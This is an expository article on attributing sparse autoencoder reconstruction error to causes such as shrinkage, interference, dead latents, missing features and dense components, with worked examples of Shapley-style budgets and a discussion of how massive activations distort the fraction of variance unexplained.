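# Error budgets for sparse autoencoders and probes: attributing reconstruction loss to its causes

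## Sparse dictionaries, their features and their errors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal states of a larger network into simpler parts. It encodes each state as a few active units and rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of directions, one per unit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal mechanisms of trained networks, use SAEs to find out which properties of its input a model represents. In practice, the rebuilt state never quite matches the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which SAEs of three sizes each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's states, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. An error budget divides the unexplained part, which researchers call dark matter, among its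 causes.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for every token, called the activation, where $d$ is often a few thousand. SAE researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

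Work on SAEs rests on an assumption about what an activation contains. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every feature has a direction of its own, so that the activation is a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the strength with which the feature is present. A feature might be "this text is in French". The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen". Only the step from features to activation has to be linear; the features themselves may depend on the text in complicated ways.

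The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the third. There is therefore no agreed number of features in a given model, which complicates an error budget with an entry for features missing from the dictionary.

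A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Superposition means using such overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed it in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon.

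When feature directions overlap, each active feature interferes with the readings of the other features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that if two neighbours are both active with strength 1, projecting the activation onto either direction gives 1.31. Sparsity keeps this interference tolerable because few features are active together. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the readings of the other two are negative, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) removes them, so the result is exact. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

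Real activations may also contain something other than a sparse sum. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that only some of a model's features are linear and write

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x),$$

with nearly all the $a_i$ equal to zero on any one input. The dense component could be random noise, features with a nonlinear form, or anything else that does not fit into a low-dimensional linear subspace. This generative picture is a hypothesis about trained models, and it has awkward cases. Shi and colleagues describe studies in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. A circle of this kind sits in a small subspace, so it is not dense, but it is not a single direction with a strength either. Several latents can approximate it piece by piece.

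### The sparse autoencoder

SAE training searches for the directions $v_i$ without any labels. The method descends from decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount. An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

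The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies an activation rule $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Each entry $z_j$ of the output is the value of one latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the products to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. These columns form the dictionary, and the number of latents is the width of the SAE. A latent is a unit of the SAE and may or may not match a feature, which belongs to the model under study.

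The training loss has two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

a squared error and a sparsity term $S$ whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses. The two pull against each other, since with more active latents the SAE can usually rebuild the activation more closely. Three versions of the activation rule and its sparsity term recur in the literature.

- The ReLU rule with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and makes $S$ the sum of the latents' values. The penalty therefore falls on how strongly latents fire as well as on how many fire.
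- The TopK rule, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. It enforces sparsity directly and needs no penalty.
- The JumpReLU rule, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives each latent its own learned threshold: values above it pass unchanged and values below it become zero. The penalty counts the active latents and ignores their strength.

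L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and in a TopK SAE it equals $k$. Many experiments use Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Engels and colleagues closely examined one that has about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, which means that fewer than one latent in 200 fires on a typical token.

The error vector is the original activation minus its reconstruction, $x - \hat{x}$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared length of the error vector divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the average activation. A low FVU does not guarantee that the latents match the model's features.

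### Linear probes

Researchers who already know which property they are looking for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe. They collect activations with labels, for example French or not French, and fit a direction $p$ and an offset $c$ so that the score $p^\top x + c$ predicts the label of an activation $x$. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The basic version in that paper averages the scores of all tokens in a passage into one number.

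A probe shares more with an SAE than the difference in training suggests. Each row of the SAE's encoder matrix also computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the activation rule then decides whether the latent fires. The generative picture applies to both readings. If a probe targets feature $i$, its score, apart from the offset, divides as follows:

$$p^\top x = \underbrace{a_i\, p^\top v_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, p^\top v_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{p^\top \mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} .$$

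High accuracy shows that a linear reading can recover the property from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many functions of the input are linearly readable even from networks with random weights. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. In another of their examples, two independent features, each either on or off, share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that $x = a_1 - a_2$. The best linear reading explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A pair of ReLUs, one for each sign, fails only when both features are on at once, so it becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer.

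### Where the error comes from

Suppose that an SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, somewhat imperfectly, with estimated strengths $\hat{a}_i$ and directions $\hat{v}_i$. Engels and colleagues make this assumption and subtract the reconstruction from the activation. The error vector then has three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \sum_{i > m} a_i v_i + \sum_{i \le m} \big(a_i v_i - \hat{a}_i \hat{v}_i\big).$$

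The terms on the right-hand side are, in order, the dense component, the features without a latent, and the errors that the SAE makes on features it has learned. Researchers can measure the left-hand side for any SAE, but they can only estimate the terms on the right because nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model.

Synthetic data avoids this difficulty. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) build 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known directions, about 34 of which are active at a time, so the generative picture holds by construction, with no dense component. They recommend a width of only 4,096 for SAEs on this data because, in their view, SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of true features. At this width, at least three-quarters of the features have no latent to themselves, however well the SAE is trained.

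The generative picture suggests six causes of error:

- Shrinkage: the right latents fire, but systematically too weakly.
- Interference: other active features with overlapping directions distort the reading of a feature.
- The amortisation gap: the encoder computes its code in one fixed pass, and the same dictionary would have allowed a better code for that input.
- Dead latents: some latents never fire on a large sample (10 million tokens, in the definition that Gao and colleagues use), so their directions contribute nothing.
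- Missing features: the model represents a feature for which the dictionary has no working latent.
- The dense component: part of the activation is not a sum of a few directions at all.

The causes of reconstruction loss overlap. A dead latent, for instance, does harm mainly by leaving a feature missing from the dictionary. The loss attributed to each cause can therefore depend on the order in which a researcher fixes them.

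Interference and the amortisation gap also overlap, as the pentagon shows. Suppose an SAE's dictionary contains exactly the five true directions, and its encoder projects the activation onto each of them. When one feature is active with strength 1, its own latent has value 1, its two neighbours have value 0.31 each, and a ReLU sets the other two to zero. The decoder adds up all three contributions and returns a vector 19 per cent too long. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives the general form of this error, in which each latent with a positive overlap adds its own direction, weighted by the overlap. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 would remove the error here. No threshold helps when two neighbouring features are both active with strength 1, because both latents should be active but each has value 1.31. Keeping the same two latents and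 solving for the strengths that best fit the activation would return exactly 1 and 1, so the error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary.

An SAE can lose dense structure, meaning variation spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified activation made of one stable direction plus Gaussian variation spread evenly over many others, all perpendicular. If there are 100 of these other directions, and the variation has the same average squared length as the stable part, each of the 100 coordinates is typically about 0.1 in size, against 1 for the stable direction. An SAE with a latent for every direction and a threshold of 0.5 would keep the stable part and lose practically all the variation, which is half of the average squared length. Recovering the variation would take dozens of active latents on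 every input, which the sparsity term is designed to prevent.

Two SAEs with the same FVU can therefore need different repairs. If features are missing, the remedy is a wider dictionary, but training one takes a lot of computation. According to Shi and colleagues, training the Gemma Scope collection took more than a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3. The extra computation is largely wasted if the new latents die. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead in SAEs trained without countermeasures, and they cite an SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. By initialising the encoder better and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, they kept the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million latents.

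If the encoder causes the error, better inference on the existing dictionary should reduce it, but extra width would not address it. Engels and colleagues tested better inference on Gemma Scope SAEs using gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds up a sparse code for each input step by step, and found only a small improvement. If a dense component causes the error, neither extra width nor better inference would help much. Gao and colleagues found that their curves of error against width fitted much better with a constant floor, an error that remains at any width, and they suggested unstructured noise in the activations as one possible explanation. Engels and colleagues propose modeling dense structure with a low-rank dense channel that runs alongside the sparse dictionary.

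## How a squared error is divided among causes

Researchers need a rule to divide the squared length of an error vector among causes, and different rules can produce different budgets from the same error. The three main approaches are to write the error vector as a sum of parts, to project it onto perpendicular subspaces, and to repair one cause at a time and measure how far the error falls.

### Sums, projections and repairs

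Dividing the error into a sum of parts starts from an account of how activations arise, as in the three-part equation of Engels and colleagues. The parts add up to the error vector by definition, but researchers can only estimate them on a real model.

A researcher can divide the error by projection, which means picking perpendicular subspaces that together fill the activation space and taking the component of the error vector in each. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the components add up to the squared error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), for example, separates the error along the direction in which activations vary most from the error in all other directions. Projection shows where the error lies but not what caused it. If the reconstruction lacks a direction altogether, the projection is the same whether the latent for that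 direction is dead or never existed.

Oracle substitution replaces one piece of the SAE with an ideal version and measures the improvement. It works best on synthetic data, where the ideal version is known. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) generated data from 16 sparse sources in 8 dimensions, with three sources active at a time. In one set-up they trained encoders to predict the true codes, so the dictionary played no role. In another they fixed the true dictionary and varied only the method of finding codes. In the third, each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes.

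In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) began with trained SAEs instead. They kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that solves for a sparse code separately for each input. They compared the results with those from running FISTA on the true dictionary, and concluded that the dictionary was the main obstacle. Their scores measure how well the codes match the true ones and how well a classifier performs on them. These scores can rank the causes but do not show how much of the squared error each one contributes.

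### When squared parts add up

Suppose that the error vector is a sum of parts, $x - \hat{x} = p_1 + \dots + p_k$. Its average squared length over many inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\lVert p_i \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}\big[p_i^\top p_j\big].$$

The terms in the second sum, called cross terms, vanish if the parts are uncorrelated, meaning that the inner product of any two parts averages zero. For perpendicular parts, the inner product is zero on every input. For others, such as the linear and nonlinear errors, it is zero only on average, because a least-squares fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the prediction. Two parts reinforce each other if their cross term is positive and partly cancel if it is negative.

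Suppose an activation is $6e_1 + 4e_2 + 3e_3 + 2e_4$, where the four directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE's latent for $e_1$ fires at 5 instead of 6, its latent for $e_2$ is dead, and it has no latent for $e_3$. The $e_4$ term represents the dense component, which would spread over many directions in a real model. The reconstruction is $5e_1$, so the error vector is $e_1 + 4e_2 + 3e_3 + 2e_4$.

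| Direction | Activation | Reconstruction | Cause of the error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 6 | 5 | Shrinkage | 1 |
| $e_2$ | 4 | 0 | Dead latent | 16 |
| $e_3$ | 3 | 0 | No latent | 9 |
| $e_4$ | 2 | 0 | Dense component | 4 |
| Total | | | | 30 |

All three approaches give this budget. Raising the first latent to 6 lowers the squared error by 1 whether the researcher does it first or last, and order doesn't change the effect of the other repairs either.

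*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives conditions under which an SAE's loss divides exactly by feature. Each latent must fire only when its own feature is present, its direction must lie within that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features must be perpendicular. The average loss is then found by multiplying each feature's frequency by the loss on that feature alone and adding the results. If $e_2$ occurred on one token in a thousand, its dead latent would add only 0.016 to the average squared error, while a dense component of the same size on every token would still add 4. Michaud and colleagues assume these conditions for convenience and acknowledge that real models' features are not perpendicular.

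### When the parts overlap

Now let the activation be $6e_1 + 5m$, where $m = 0.6e_1 + 0.8e_3$ is also a unit vector and has a cosine of 0.6 with $e_1$. The SAE has a single latent, for $e_1$, and its encoder projects the activation onto that direction, so the latent's value is $6 + 5 \times 0.6 = 9$ instead of 6. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the same formula for matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks one direction at a time and never revises that direction's strength.

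The activation is $9e_1 + 4e_3$ and the reconstruction is $9e_1$, so the error vector is $4e_3$, with a squared length of 16. This error is the sum of the missing feature, $5m$, and the interference, $-3e_1$. Their squared lengths are 25 and 9, which add up to 34. Adding the cross term, $2 \times 5 \times (-3) \times 0.6 = -18$, gives 16.

Averaging over more inputs would not remove this cross term. If the missing feature has strength $b$ and a cosine of $\rho$ with the latent's direction, the error from its absence has squared length $b^2$, the error from interference has squared length $b^2\rho^2$, and the cross term is $-2b^2\rho^2$. The cross term is negative on every input where the missing feature is active, because that feature produces both errors.

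Oracle substitution gives two different budgets here, depending on the order of the repairs. If the researcher repairs the interference first, by setting the latent to its true value of 6, the error vector becomes $5m$ and the squared error rises from 16 to 25, so the entry for interference is −9. Adding a latent for $m$ with value 5 then removes all 25. If the researcher adds the latent for $m$ first, the error vector becomes $-3e_1$ and the squared error falls from 16 to 9, so the entry for the missing feature is 7. Correcting the original latent then removes the remaining 9.

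| Rule | Interference | Missing feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of each part | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Repair interference, then the missing feature | −9 | 25 | 16 |
| Repair the missing feature, then interference | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Repair each alone, from the original SAE | −9 | 7 | −2 |
| Average over both orders | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The last cause the researcher repairs receives the full squared length of its own part, because only that part of the error remains. A negative cross term is a reason to be wary of large entries at the end of the sequence, while a positive one would inflate the entries at the beginning.

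### Choosing an order or an average

Computer vision researchers have met the same problem. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts the mistakes of object detectors into six types and defines an oracle to correct each type. An existing toolkit applied its corrections cumulatively. Swapping the order of two of them drastically reduced the apparent contribution of background error (detections where there is no object), although the detector's output was the same. *TIDE* recommends repairing each type alone, starting from the original system, partly because developers never eliminate one type of error completely before they start on the next. Repairing each cause alone estimates what a single repair would gain now, but these estimates need not add up to the total error. In the overlapping example they add up to −2, for an error of 16.

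The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of a joint project, averages each cause's entry over all possible orders. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list four properties that together single it out:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two causes that make the same difference in every combination receive equal shares.
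- A cause that never makes a difference receives nothing.
- If the total is the sum of two quantities, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

Statisticians average over orders in this way to divide the variance that a regression explains among its variables. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces the practice to work by Lindeman and colleagues in 1980.

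In the overlapping example, the missing feature receives the average of 25 and 7, which is 16, and interference receives the average of −9 and 9, which is 0. Six causes have 720 possible orders, but for a squared error the shares can be found without computing each one. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves that when the total is the variance of a sum, the Shapley value of each term is its covariance with the sum. The same algebra applies to squared lengths, so the share of part $p_i$ is the average of $p_i^\top (x - \hat{x})$. This splits every cross term equally between its two parts, which again gives $25 - 9 = 16$ for the missing feature and $9 - 9 = 0$ for interference.

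The entry is zero even though the latent's value is 9 and the right value is 6. The error vector, $4e_3$, is perpendicular to $e_1$, so no change to the latent's value could make the error shorter, and 9 gives the best reconstruction for a dictionary that contains only $e_1$.

The result also depends on what counts as a repair. The true feature strengths in a language model are unknown, so researchers who replace an encoder solve for the code that best fits the activation. With only $e_1$ in the dictionary, the best-fitting value is still 9, so replacing the encoder removes no error. Adding a latent for $m$ and solving again then removes all 16. If the latent for $m$ is added first, with value 5, the missing feature is assigned 7 and the encoder 9, as before. The averages are now 11.5 for the missing feature and 4.5 for the encoder, although the SAE and the averaging rule are the same.

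This affects how to interpret experiments that swap encoders. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues run a better algorithm on an SAE's own dictionary, they measure the gain from repairing the encoder before the dictionary. We can't infer from a small gain there how much the same algorithm would gain on a good dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues address that question by holding the true dictionary fixed and comparing encoders on it.

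### Faults with negative entries

A real fault can have a negative entry if it partly cancels another. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example in which one quantity has a variance of 1 and a second is always −2 times the first. The variance of their sum is 1, and their Shapley values are −1 and 2. When the quantities are investment returns, they interpret the negative share as a reward for hedging a risk.

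Owen and Prieur consider negative importance a conceptual problem, because a variable with no influence would then rank above one that matters. They avoid it by valuing each set of variables by how much variance the best prediction from that set explains, which never falls as the set grows. An SAE researcher could do something similar by re-solving for the best code after each addition to the dictionary. The entries would then measure how much each addition could help, but no longer how much the existing faults offset each other.

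*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that when one machine-learning model supplies inputs to another, improving the first can make the second worse, even after the second is retrained on the new inputs. In one example, two models have errors that tend to offset each other, and improving only one model reduces this offsetting. The paper also reports such failures in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

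Cancellation also appears to occur inside trained SAEs. Delisle and Tan found groups of latents that together rebuild the direction in which activations vary most. Each latent also points partly in other directions, and those sideways components can cancel. In four language models, they took the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage and removed only the component outside the dominant direction. The average rise in prediction loss was 88 to 100 per cent of the rise from removing the whole latent. This fits the explanation that removing one latent leaves the sideways components of the others uncancelled. A latent may therefore seem important in a removal test more because its removal breaks this cancellation than because of what it represents.

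### Causes inside other causes

Some causes are special cases of others. A dead latent, for instance, is one reason a feature may be missing. In the perpendicular example, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are both missing features, with a combined squared error of 25. A budget that listed 25 for missing features, 16 for dead latents, 1 for shrinkage and 4 for the dense component would count the 16 twice and come to 46 instead of 30.

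Averaging over repair orders makes the entries add up to the total error, but an entry can differ from the error that repairing its cause alone would remove. Repairing the dead latent first gives 16 for dead latents and 9 for missing features, while repairing all missing features first gives 0 for dead latents and 25 for missing features. The average for dead latents is 8 and for missing features 17, although reviving the dead latent alone would remove 16. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) describes an extreme version of this problem in regression. If $d$ variables are perfect copies but only one of them influences the outcome, the Shapley value of that variable is its whole effect divided by $d$, which is close to zero when $d$ is large.

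A clearer budget would list 25 for missing features, of which 16 is due to a dead latent. For squared errors, such subtotals are consistent with the Shapley value. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that when several terms of a sum are merged, the merged term receives their combined share of the variance. This does not hold for every measure of loss, and it fails for the standard deviation. In another of their examples, any two of three participants can produce the whole total, so each receives a third. If two of them merge, the pair receives everything and the other participant receives nothing. Merging causes could also change the shares in a budget for the splice cost, the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, because that cost is not a squared length.

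On a real SAE, it is also unclear which missing feature to attribute to a dead latent, because a latent that never fires gives little indication of what it would have learned. Gao and colleagues revive dead latents with an auxiliary loss that typically trains 512 of them at a time on the remaining error, without assigning any of them to a feature. The example assumes that the dead latent belongs to $e_2$. If it learned $e_3$ when revived, the entry for dead latents would be 9 instead of 16.

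## What variance explained measures and what it hides

An error budget needs a total to divide. For most SAEs, the published total is the FVU or its complement, variance explained. In full, the FVU is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2}, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[x].$$

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses this version. Other researchers compute the fraction differently, and the choice can change the score by a factor of several.

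### Variants of the formula

An uncentred variant of FVU doesn't subtract the mean from the activations, and divides the error by $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$, which equals the variance plus $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. If the squared length of the mean is three times the variance, the denominator grows fourfold and an FVU of 0.20 becomes 0.05. A reconstruction that outputs the mean for every token, and so carries no information about the input, would score 0.25 instead of 1.

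Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, tested K-means clustering as a simple alternative to SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M. K-means sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group. At first he accidentally calculated variance explained without subtracting the mean. With 4,096 groups at layer 4, subtracting it lowered variance explained from 0.804 to 0.720, which implies that the squared mean was about 43 per cent of the variance.

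*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) uses another variant, $\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})/\mathrm{Var}(x)$, which changes the numerator to the variance of the error. Variance ignores constant offsets, so an SAE whose reconstructions all missed by the same vector would get a perfect score. The decoder bias should absorb most of any such offset on the training data, but one could reappear on a different kind of text.

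The order of averaging and dividing matters more. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 1, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Dividing the average squared error by the average squared distance gives 1.5/101, or about 0.015. Dividing for each token first gives 0.01 and 0.5, which average 0.255. Averaging the ratios gives most weight to tokens near the mean, where the denominator can be close to zero.

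The same choice between pooling and averaging arises for dimensions. If the numbers above belonged to two dimensions instead of two tokens, pooling them would give 0.015 and averaging their separate FVUs would give 0.255. The average also depends on the coordinate axes. If the two dimensions are uncorrelated in both the activations and the errors, rotating the axes by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.015. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this dependence by summing the variances of all dimensions before dividing, although its numerator, too, ignores constant offsets.

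Comparing scores that use different definitions of variance explained can reverse a conclusion. Heimersheim first compared clustering scores, computed as a ratio of averages, with published SAE scores from the benchmark suite SAEBench, which averaged the ratios of individual tokens. Clustering, which in effect uses one active latent per token, seemed to explain up to 90 per cent of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. When Heimersheim used the same definition for both, clustering explained 72 to 87 per cent, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. The two definitions gave roughly proportional scores within each of the two layers tested, but the ratio differed between the layers. Either definition can therefore rank SAEs trained on the same layer, but scores from different layers are harder to compare.

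Preprocessing also affects variance explained. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's entries, scale the result to length 1, and then compute errors. Without this scaling, tokens with very long activations can dominate both the numerator and denominator of the fraction.

### One direction with most of the variance

Language models commonly have massive activations, which are unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan attribute them to early feed-forward layers and link them to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention whatever their content. A few such outliers can account for most of the variance. If one token in a hundred lies 100 times as far from the mean as the others, it contributes 10,000 times as much squared distance as each of them, and about 99 per cent of the total.

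Because these outliers lie in nearly the same direction, most of the variance is along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models they studied. They call the rest content variance.

To see what this does to the FVU, let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1, $V$ the total variance and $w_1$ the share of $V$ along $v_1$. The error vector $e$ has a component $e_\parallel$ along $v_1$ and a component $e_\perp$ perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up to that of $e$. Dividing each by the variance available in its own subspace gives

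$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1 \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2}{w_1 V}}_{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}} + (1-w_1)\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2}{(1-w_1) V}}_{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}} .$$

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is negligible and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

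Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. They compared the two sides of this approximation for nine models and found that it held to within 0.2 per cent in all of them. Results for six of the nine, on 200,000 test tokens from Wikipedia articles, appear below.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
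| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 per cent of the variance but leave 33.0 per cent of the content variance unexplained. A reconstruction that reproduced the first principal component perfectly and lost everything else would explain 99.89 per cent of the variance. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs have about 180 times the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of the Qwen SAEs, but a lower content FVU.

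The denominator also distorts comparisons between models of different sizes. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports a small experiment on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with eight active latents per token. The squared error per token was nearly four times as large in the larger model, but the variance was about 18 times as large, so variance explained rose from 0.807 to 0.961. The average error relative to the length of the activation also rose, from 0.51 to 0.58. Each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, so the errors partly reflect undertraining, but the growth of the variance is a property of the models.

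Conversely, removing massive activations can make an SAE's score much worse. In the image model DINOv2, PC1 held 96 per cent of the variance, and Delisle and Tan's SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.34. In a version of the model with registers, which are extra tokens for storing intermediate results, PC1 held only 4 per cent of the variance. Total FVU rose to 0.43 for that version's SAEs, while content FVU rose only to 0.44.

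### Which tokens enter the average

Massive activations often occur on the first token of a sequence, but leaving that token out may not solve the problem. Lieberum and colleagues mask padding, start-of-text and end-of-text tokens when they compute FVU. They also found that reconstruction error rises from near zero over the first few tokens of a sequence.

Whether excluding the first position works depends on the model and on how the researcher feeds in the text. When Delisle and Tan dropped that position and recomputed the principal components, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2, but stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's software normally adds a marker at the beginning of each sequence. Without the marker, dropping the first position left PC1 with 91 per cent of the variance, so large activations must also have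 occurred at later positions.

The length of the text passages matters too, because short passages contain proportionally more first tokens. Delisle and Tan evaluated one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M under several conditions:

| Passages | Tokens included | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | All | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 tokens | All but the first | 80% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
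| 512 tokens | All | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 tokens | All | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

Total FVU rises fivefold from the shortest passages to the longest, while content FVU falls slightly. Anyone who compared this SAE on long passages with another SAE on short ones could mistake the effect of passage length for a difference in quality.

When long activations are filtered out during training, an SAE's FVU can depend heavily on which tokens are scored. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 without the activations that lay more than ten times the median distance from the mean. On the remaining tokens, these SAEs had an FVU of 0.093, slightly better than the 0.094 of standard SAEs. On all tokens, their FVU was 3.5, far worse than predicting the mean, while standard SAEs had an FVU of 0.004. The score on the remaining tokens leaves out a failure that would matter to anyone who ran the SAE on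 complete texts, and the score on all tokens contains little information about ordinary tokens.

Another reason not to drop first tokens without comment is that replacing them with their reconstructions can harm the model's predictions more than replacing later tokens does. Gao and colleagues found this even though first tokens were very easy to reconstruct.

Released SAE collections vary widely in how much their total FVU understates content error. In Delisle and Tan's sample from Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, the median content FVU was 2.1 times the total FVU. One of the collection's SAEs for the middle of the 1-billion-parameter model explains 88 per cent of all variance but only 73 per cent of content variance. In the original Gemma Scope, content and total FVU were within 6 per cent of each other at most of the layers tested, but content FVU was 1.56 times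 total FVU at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. For an OpenAI SAE trained on GPT-2, the ratio was 1.03 when the activations were normalised as in training and 10.9 when they were on their original scale.

### Removing the component before training

PC1 can also affect what the SAE learns. Delisle and Tan tested this with a method they call bypass. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. Bypass lowered content FVU in all nine models. The reduction was 33.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B (from 0.330 to 0.218) and between 0.8 and 4.9 per cent in the other eight. The splice cost also fell, by up to 44 per cent.

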